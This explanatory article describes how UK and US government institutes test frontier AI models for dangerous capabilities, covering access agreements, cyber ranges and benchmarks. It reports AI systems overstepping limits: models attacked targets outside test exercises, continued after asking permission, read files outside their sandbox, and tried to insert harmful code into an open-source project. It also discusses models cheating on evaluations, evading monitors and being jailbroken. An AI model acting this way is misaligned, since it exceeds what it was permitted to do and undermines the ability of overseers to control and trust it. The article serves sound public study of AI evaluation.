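# Government testing of AI models: shared test frameworks and the legal and technical standards for model safety

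## What model testing is and which government bodies do it

In government testing of AI models, public agencies examine advanced AI systems for abilities and weaknesses that could threaten national security or public safety. The best-known of these agencies are the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom (UK AISI) and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the United States. CAISSI is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. Both test private companies' models, mostly with the companies' consent, and neither can keep a model off the market on its own authority.

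Most of this work concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft letters, so testers cannot infer its dangers from its intended use and have to look for them. Because the definition is relative, a model at the frontier this year will fall behind next year even if it doesn't change. Everyday usage is looser. For example, Scale AI recently ran a single chemistry test on roughly 30 "frontier" models, which is too many for all of them to be among the most capable.

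A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model before its public release and depends on agreements under which companies grant early access. Governments also test models that are already out. Testers need no agreement with the developer to assess open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. NIST lists assessments of several Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the US centre evaluated in April 2026, and GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released that June.

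### Capability, safeguards and alignment

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. One example is DualChem, a benchmark (a standardised test for AI) that Scale AI developed in partnership with the US centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it consists of 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, which experts curated and PhD-level evaluators reviewed. The questions are "dual-use", meaning the same procedure can yield a useful material or a harmful one. Models generally answered about half correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. Scale does not publish the questions, because models can learn a widely circulated test and then score well without the underlying ability.

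A score of 67% measures how much of this chemistry a model gets right, but not whether a beginner with access to the model could make anything dangerous. To find that out, officials need an uplift study, an experiment that compares people who have the model's help with people who do not.

A safeguard test measures how well a model's protections stop people from misusing it. These protections include training the model to refuse certain requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. A tester might present a forbidden request as a scene from a novel, or break it into innocent-looking pieces, and count how often a harmful answer gets through.

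DualChem includes a gentler check on safeguards. Models answered most of the questions that they had identified as potentially dual-use. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but told FedScoop that the data showed no such pattern. This is a real gap, but the finding is limited because the questions were deliberately ambiguous, so some of the answers were presumably legitimate. The check also did not measure how the models would fare against a determined attacker.

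An alignment test measures what a model is inclined to do, whereas a capability test measures what it can do. For example, if a tester sets a programming task and leaves the expected answers in a file the model can open, an alignment test checks whether the model opens the file instead of solving the task. The US centre discusses this problem in a research post, "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations". An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Cheating is troubling in itself, and it also makes capability scores unreliable, because a model that copies the answers gets credit for an ability it has not shown.

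Testers have to keep these measurements separate because one can mask another. If a model refuses every question about toxins, a careless tester may record that it knows nothing about them. Testers therefore often reduce or remove the safeguards when they evaluate capability. A low score then reflects the model's ability rather than its refusals, provided the testers have also made a serious effort to draw that ability out.

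### Frameworks, guidance, standards and laws

Four kinds of document deal with how companies should test models and what should follow from the results. They differ a good deal in who writes them and how binding they are, though public debate often treats them as interchangeable.

| Document | Who writes it | What happens to someone who ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The AI company itself | The company breaks a public promise. It faces a legal penalty only where a law obliges it to keep that promise. |
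| Agency guidance | A government agency such as NIST | Usually nothing, though customers and courts may treat the guidance as a picture of good practice. |
| Technical standard | Experts, many of them from industry, working through a standards body | No penalty, unless a law or contract requires the standard. A company may lose a certificate or a customer. |
| Law | A legislature, often with a regulator filling in the detail | Fines, court orders or other penalties that the law provides. |

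A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. It might commit the company to tightening security and restricting access once a model gives beginners substantial help towards a biological weapon. The company chooses the threshold, usually runs the test, and can revise the policy.

Agency guidance carries more public authority but usually no more legal force. The US centre's draft *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" is the US government's new abbreviation for AI) is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Even if NIST adopts it unchanged, a developer that runs its uplift studies quite differently would not break any rule.

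A technical standard is an agreed written specification or method. NIST helps industry develop voluntary standards but does not impose them. The line between standards and law is less firm than in the table, because a legislature can require companies to meet a voluntary standard or reward those that do.

American executive orders direct federal agencies and do not by themselves create new duties for private companies. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary review of certain frontier models and expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing.

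A later order shows the same limit. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence". The order could not change the statute, which still defines "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, therefore received 60 days to draft a definition for Congress to consider.

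### The British and American institutes

The UK and US governments each founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Britain hosted the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The British institute grew out of a government task force on frontier AI and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is a research organisation, not a regulator. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI, and focused its work more closely on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. That focus did not include bias or freedom of speech.

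The American institute has changed its name twice, and its mandate is harder to follow. It began inside NIST under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. PubKGroup's legal news digest, *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, relayed a description of it as an office that worked to understand and define the risks inherent in AI systems and offered guidance on mitigating them. Under its first name, the institute drafted guidelines and carried out a joint pre-deployment evaluation with its British counterpart. The Commerce and State departments also hosted the first meeting of what is now the International Network, a group of government testing bodies.

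On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (ARI, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). Lutnick gave a political reason for the change. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* quotes him complaining that "censorship and regulations" had operated under the guise of national security and promising that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The institute had never held regulatory powers, so his complaint fits the previous administration's general approach better than the institute's own work.

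The same statement gave CAISI six duties:

- write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
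- look for security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence arising from the use of adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways into a system or hidden triggers for harmful behaviour);
- coordinate evaluation work with other federal agencies;
- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and work for US dominance of international AI standards.

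MacKenzie, writing for ARI, called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", which fits the testing itself well. The centre stayed inside NIST, kept working through voluntary agreements and continued joint work with UK AISI. But it also has duties on foreign competitors and foreign regulation. Nothing like them appears in the description of the first institute, and they make the centre partly an advocate for the industry whose products it tests.

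The list also gives the centre different things to look for in American models and adversaries' systems. For American models, it emphasizes dangerous capabilities. The phrase "covert, malicious behavior", which comes closest to what an alignment test looks for, appears only in the duty on adversaries' systems. The wording neither forbids nor requires alignment tests of American models.

The second renaming came in autumn 2026, most likely between 29 September and 12 October. Trump's order on terminology is dated 29 September, and by the next day NIST's topic page on AI, which dates from 2017, was titled "Super intelligence". Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the full new name on 12 October, and NIST's own site used it by late November.

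The White House's official reason for the new vocabulary is that the term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). That reason covers the change of wording across the whole government, and the timing and wording make it safe to infer that it also applies to the centre. It doesn't explain why the centre's new name puts innovation ahead of standards, since simply exchanging the terms would have produced "Center for SI Standards and Innovation".

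Trump's order defines "superintelligence" (SI) as whatever existing US law defines as artificial intelligence, so CAISSI's field is exactly as wide as before. It is not limited to superintelligence as most specialists use the term, meaning a hypothetical intellect beyond the best human minds. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six duties as the 2025 statement, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable difference is that it refers generally to NIST staff instead of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which Commerce had named as a partner on standards.

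The larger changes of 2026 were in the centre's leadership. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October Reuters, citing The Information, said three senior officials would move to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the move.

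According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), by 8 November staff were reporting to the White House, the centre had no permanent leader, and it had stopped publishing its research. A draft on uplift is now open for comment, so the halt was either partial or short. The centre, which NIST describes as industry's main point of contact for testing, now answers in practice to officials who also make the president's AI policy.

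### Other US agencies

CAISSI leads only unclassified evaluations. Executive Order 14409 assigns classified testing of cyber capabilities to other parts of the government and gives NIST a consulting role. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence agency in the Department of War, decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps develop the classified test and issues binding directives on defending civilian federal networks. The Treasury helps design the voluntary review and is responsible under the order for a clearinghouse through which government and industry coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The Department of Energy, whose national laboratories hold the government's nuclear-weapons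 expertise, has no named role in the order, but NIST lists it among the agencies that develop evaluation methods and conduct assessments with CAISSI.

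## How agencies get access to models before release

Developers that agree to early testing by UK AISI or its American counterpart can grant different levels of access. These range from the same chat window any customer gets to a version of the model without safeguards, along with the model's reasoning and the company's own test records. The conclusions a tester can fairly draw depend on what access the company provides and for how long.

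### Levels of access

| What the tester gets | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|
| The ordinary interface | What a customer could get out of the product. A refusal may hide an ability. |
| A version with safeguards reduced or removed | What the model can do, provided the tester also works hard to draw the ability out. |
| The model's full written reasoning | Often why the model acted as it did, and whether it suspected a test. |
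| Fine-tuning (further training on the tester's own examples) | Whether a little extra training brings out hidden abilities or strips away refusals. |
| The weights (the model's trained parameters) | All of the above without the developer's help, plus what happens inside the model as it works. |
| Internal documents | Whether the developer's safety claims match its own evidence, and which risks it did not test. |

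Companies can combine these as they like, so a tester may have internal documents but no version without safeguards, or the reverse.

Refusals can badly distort a capability score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, includes a 60-question test of the hands-on knowledge involved in making biological weapons. Astra scored 63%, or 90% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. The expert baseline was 80%, so a tester with only the ordinary version could not tell whether the model knew more or less than the experts. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, left refused questions out of the score in its own knowledge tests. For some other tests, OpenAI gave it a version without the biology safeguards.

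People who test safeguards need the protections switched on, but it helps them to see more than a customer sees. OpenAI gave four private organisations "grey-box" access to Astra, which let them see at what stage the system had blocked an attack, while a customer learns only that the request failed. Testers who know which filter caught an attack can concentrate on getting past that filter.

Access to a model's reasoning matters most in alignment tests. UK AISI put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which someone had apparently left internet access on by accident, and in some runs the model attacked targets outside the exercise. Its raw reasoning showed that it had often considered what was in scope, though its actions alone could have been mistaken for confusion about the rules. In some runs it asked for permission, recognised that the reply was an automated message, and carried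 on anyway. The reasoning also gave AISI reason for caution, because Astra frequently considered whether the whole setting was simulated.

Without such access, even simple comparisons can fail. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, wanted to know how often Astra's reasoning mentioned that the model might be in a test. Apollo could not read the reasoning of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

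Developers are most reluctant to share weights, since anyone who copies them has the model. Testers can count on getting weights only for open-weight models. Fine-tuning access is less risky for the developer, who can keep the weights on its own machines while the tester supplies the training examples. OpenAI acknowledges that fine-tuning might bring out behaviour that neither its own tests nor its partners' tests found.

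Internal documents also help testers by showing them where to look. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers internal security information, non-public configurations and models at several stages of development. The researchers also worked with early safeguards and with data from the classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. This material would help a competitor or an attacker if it leaked, so companies have a fair reason to want strict rules on handling it.

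The time available limits what testers can do with their access. Outside evaluators have had anything from no time before release to more than 20 working days. A few days is enough to run existing tests, but designing new ones for a particular model takes longer. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. Apollo found little misbehaviour but warned that this was not substantial evidence either way, because the testing period was short and the model so often recognised that it was in a test.

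### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. After it was renamed CAISI, the institute renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. In *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, Axios quoted a spokesperson who called the agreements "ongoing" and said they reflected updated memorandums of understanding (MOUs). An MOU records what two parties intend to do and usually cannot be enforced in court.

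On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with three more companies: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterwards, and carry out related research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Some tests draw on secrets, such as details of weapons or government networks, that officials could not type into a company's ordinary service. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes from across government.

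By the date of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that had not been released. That is a substantial number for a small unit, but it appears to include evaluations done after release, so it does not mean that CAISI had tested 40 models before release. NIST did not name the models or say how many evaluations found a serious problem.

NIST did not publish the agreements with its announcement either, and its description omits the terms that matter most in a dispute:

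- whether a company must submit every frontier model or may choose which ones;
- how long before release it must do so, and who decides which version CAISI receives;
- whether CAISI may publish its findings without the company's consent;
- what the company must do if CAISI finds a serious problem.

NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that companies decide for themselves what to fix. Executive Order 14409, signed four weeks later, added a separate voluntary window of up to 30 days for the government to examine covered frontier models, but did not make the agreements compulsory.

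Companies sometimes act quickly on government findings. According to a summary of OpenAI's post *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI's demonstration attack got past the protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It had obvious reasons to welcome the finding, since the flaws threatened its own customers and were quick to fix. A finding that called for months of delay would be a much harder test of a voluntary agreement.

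### The British arrangements

UK AISI's access also depends on agreement, and no statute entitles it to see or test a model. The government elected in 2024 promised in its first King's Speech to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models. In October 2026 it was preparing to push for tougher AI security and call for international regulation, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

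In practice, AISI has often had good access. From May 2025 it attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse on a weekly cycle, using tools unavailable to the public. Anthropic has said that government testers' findings led it to change its defences. Continuing work has an advantage over a single test just before launch because the developer can repair a weakness and have the same testers attack the fix.

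Outsiders can find it hard to learn whether such a test took place. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it published its safety report late and would not confirm whether AISI had taken part in testing. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) quotes a letter in which the lawmakers called the delay a "failure to honour" a commitment Google had made at an international summit. Google DeepMind then told Fortune that AISI and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5. It did not give dates, so it is unclear whether AISI had finished before the public first used the model.

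### What developers report about government tests

System cards, which the companies write, are the main public record of these tests. The GPT-6 Astra card, published on 3 September 2026, describes UK AISI's part in some detail. AISI built a new alignment test for the model, based on real cases in which AI agents had attacked open-source software projects. It also ran four tests relevant to whether Astra could evade monitoring.

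According to OpenAI's card, AISI had "a limited amount of testing time" and could not complete the monitoring tests in which the model acts as an agent. AISI therefore knew less about whether Astra could get around monitors in practice, and made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall. When OpenAI released the model, AISI was still running follow-up experiments on whether Astra had attacked outside targets only because it took them for simulations.

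In its account of these tests, OpenAI doesn't say how many days AISI had or mention any change it made because of them. OpenAI may have made changes without reporting them, so readers can't tell from the account whether government testing affected this release.

Other developers have reported less. Anthropic sells some of its strongest models in two forms: Claude Fable, which is generally available, and Claude Mythos, which has looser safeguards and goes only to vetted organisations. In the system card for version 5.1 of both, Anthropic reports that a "partner" saw Mythos exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. It does not identify the partner in that passage, so readers cannot tell from it whether the partner was a government agency.

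The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made the same complaint about Google's card for Gemini 3, which did not name its external testers. He argued that named testers could at least confirm the basic facts on the day of release, even if their full reports took longer. This seems right, and it would do the developer little harm, since naming a tester reveals no weakness in the model. The tester could then object if the developer had overstated the testing.

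### Late, partial and refused access

An agency can get early access to a model and still not properly test the version that is released. In spring 2026, UK AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and needed only six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's protections across many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI then changed the safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final configuration, and concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the repair worked. OpenAI said that outside attackers it had enlisted confirmed that the final version blocked the serious cyber jailbreaks already known. This is some evidence, but OpenAI ran the exercise and reported the result itself. Access agreements therefore need to cover the version the company releases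 and leave time for a second test after repairs.

Agencies have a harder problem when a developer refuses access outright. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving UK AISI access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model although it gave access to similar American organisations. AISI had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

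After the refusal, AISI could not gain access to Mythos 5.1 as a customer either, because only selected US organisations could use it. It could still use Fable 5.1, which runs on the same underlying model. AISI could have tested Fable's safeguards this way, but would have learned much less about the abilities behind them. As Ticong points out, a later review can still uncover problems, but it comes too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch. This matters less for a model that runs on the company's own servers, because the company can repair or withdraw it. It would matter far more for an open-weight model, since nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

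Anthropic did not publicly explain its refusal. The restriction to American users does not fully explain it, because AISI tested Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction. For those tests, AISI deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the cyber safeguards. According to Ticong, it recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations. The pause might explain the refusal, but nobody involved has said so.

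A developer's own government can also block access, as events later that month showed. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure first (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). This is a reasonable concern when a model can find unknown software flaws, but it is a reason for a short delay, not for excluding an ally. In this case, even a short delay meant AISI could not test the models before launch, because OpenAI and Anthropic had released them on 22 September, two days before Politico's report.

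In October, the White House dropped its objection to American developers sharing models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when relying on someone else's technology (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The reversal did not oblige any company to share a model, so Anthropic could lawfully refuse AISI again.

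## How government testers measure a model's dangerous abilities

To measure a dangerous ability, testers choose a threat, build tasks that represent it, draw out the model's best performance, score the attempts, and compare the scores with those of people or earlier models. Their choices at any step can change the result. UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a useful example of the whole process.

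### The steps of an evaluation

Testers have to define a threat specifically before they can test for it. "Cyber risk" could mean fraud, spying or the sabotage of a power station, and each would need different test tasks. In this case, AISI wanted to know whether the model could take over a company's network by itself.

Testers then need a safe substitute for the real target. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI has 95 of these challenges at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder. Real attacks link dozens of steps, and a model that can manage each one separately may still fail to put them together. Testers therefore also use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks on which the model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from exploring a corporate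 network to taking full control of it.

The next step is elicitation, the effort testers make, with tools, prompts and computing time, to bring out a model's full ability. AISI told Mythos Preview explicitly to attack, gave it access to the simulated network, and allowed it 100 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.)

A model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat the task. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Counting steps lets testers tell weaker models apart even when none finishes the task.

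Finally, testers need something to compare the score with. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model after Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The comparison with people is less exact, because AISI estimated the 20 hours that a human expert would need for The Last Ones.

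AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. It made no claim about well-defended networks, because the range had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts leave a lot of room for luck. Suppose a model fails all ten. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^10. The highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, using the conventional 5% cut-off, is the one that solves

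(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

A model that has failed ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, using a one-sided 95% bound. An attacker with a 26% chance per attempt would have about a 70% chance of getting in at least once in four attempts. Testers would need about 100 straight failures to bring the bound down to 3%, which is expensive when each attempt takes many hours. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues a test where the uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimate is precise enough.

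Small samples also make it hard to compare models. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in May 2026, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the earlier version. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. Results on "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an attack on industrial control systems, were better evidence of progress. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version could not complete it.

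### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

By then models had completed both of AISI's ranges, and AISI needed harder ones to tell the best models apart. AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would take. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. AISI warns that the time a person needs is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model, since models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly.

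AISI spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. AISI planted no route for the attacker to find, as it had in The Last Ones, and added many of the protections that security specialists recommend. The model's task was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems.

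AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December 2026 in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed attempts | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost to succeed | – | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated fault in the computing infrastructure cut short a twelfth attempt by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve attempts are much firmer evidence than three in ten. By the same calculation as before, they put its true success rate on this range above about 78%. AISI also said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level in OpenAI's safety framework.

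Headlines focused on the fastest attempt, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months people spent building the range. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) rightly objects that this compares building a test with passing it. AISI has not published a human attacker's time for Zero Energy.

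### What Zero Energy means for real networks

Several features of the test made the models' task easier than a real attack. The most awkward was an error in the network's configuration, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively started in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold in the network, so the result does not show that they could have broken in from outside. In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests for models that start outside the network and models that start with a foothold.

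The range also had no people or AI systems to investigate alerts or respond to the attack, only automated software protecting individual machines. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The models' cyber safeguards were also switched off, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do.

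The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. This gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through, so it could have hindered or helped them. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might improve on them.

The private security tester Irregular had reached a more reassuring result in September. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Testers have no common definition of "hardened", so the two findings may not conflict. Irregular also measured how well the model avoided detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although it had improved on other skills. Zero Energy did not test how well the model avoided detection, so adding an active security team might change the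 outcome more than adding any of the other missing protections.

Even with these limits, the result is strong evidence that careful configuration alone will not stop the best models from taking over a network once they have a foothold. The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which Peter Haigh argued that progress in frontier AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

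Most organisations currently face cruder attacks. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers often used cheap open models, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. These attacks resemble The Last Ones more than Zero Energy. For a poorly defended organisation, models that anyone can download may matter more in the short term than GPT-6.2 Astra.

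### CAISI's assessments of Chinese models

CAISI has tested several such models from Chinese developers and published the results. Its first large comparison, in September 2025, covered three models from DeepSeek and four leading American models on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on nearly all of them, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models cost more, were much easier to hijack or jailbreak, and repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. The last measure has little to do with dangerous capability, but it fits CAISI's duty to look for foreign influence.

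Two months later, CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at that point, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it to be about eight months behind frontier American models.

To express a gap in months, CAISI first combines many test results into one score. Its method draws on item response theory, a statistical approach from educational testing that accounts for differences in question difficulty. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model with even odds of solving a task (a 50% chance) would have ten-to-one odds (about 91%) with 400 more points. CAISI can then look for an earlier American model with a similar score and compare release dates.

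CAISI's most detailed recent assessment is of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026. This selection comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and gives scores in per cent:

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known software flaws into working attacks | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
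| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025 | Solve advanced school mathematics problems | 97.8 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

The science and mathematics tests have become too easy to separate these models, but the two software tests separate them better. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 36 on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. One likely reason the gaps differ is that models can learn public test material during training. Another possible reason is that SWE-Bench Verified leaves the best models less room to pull ahead.

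Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. One of the most useful things a government tester can do is check a developer's claims with questions the developer has never seen.

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber capability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI similarly estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind leading closed models in cyber capability. In AISI's 2025 tests, the gap had been six to ten months.

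GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on whether a request looked malicious. The model refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building attacks step by step without an obviously malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI treats these results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who downloads it can remove the refusals altogether.

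Fewer refusals can also help defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after the safeguards on American models got in the way. A low refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of harm unless testers know who is asking.

In July, CAISI and UK AISI together tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, days before the planned release of its weights. It scored 32% on ExploitBench but never achieved the most serious outcome, full control over what code the target runs. The leading American models achieved this in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the range in one of ten attempts, and no model had completed it before April.

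Scores are also hard to compare across reports. The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's own report gives 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so the agencies probably ran the test differently.

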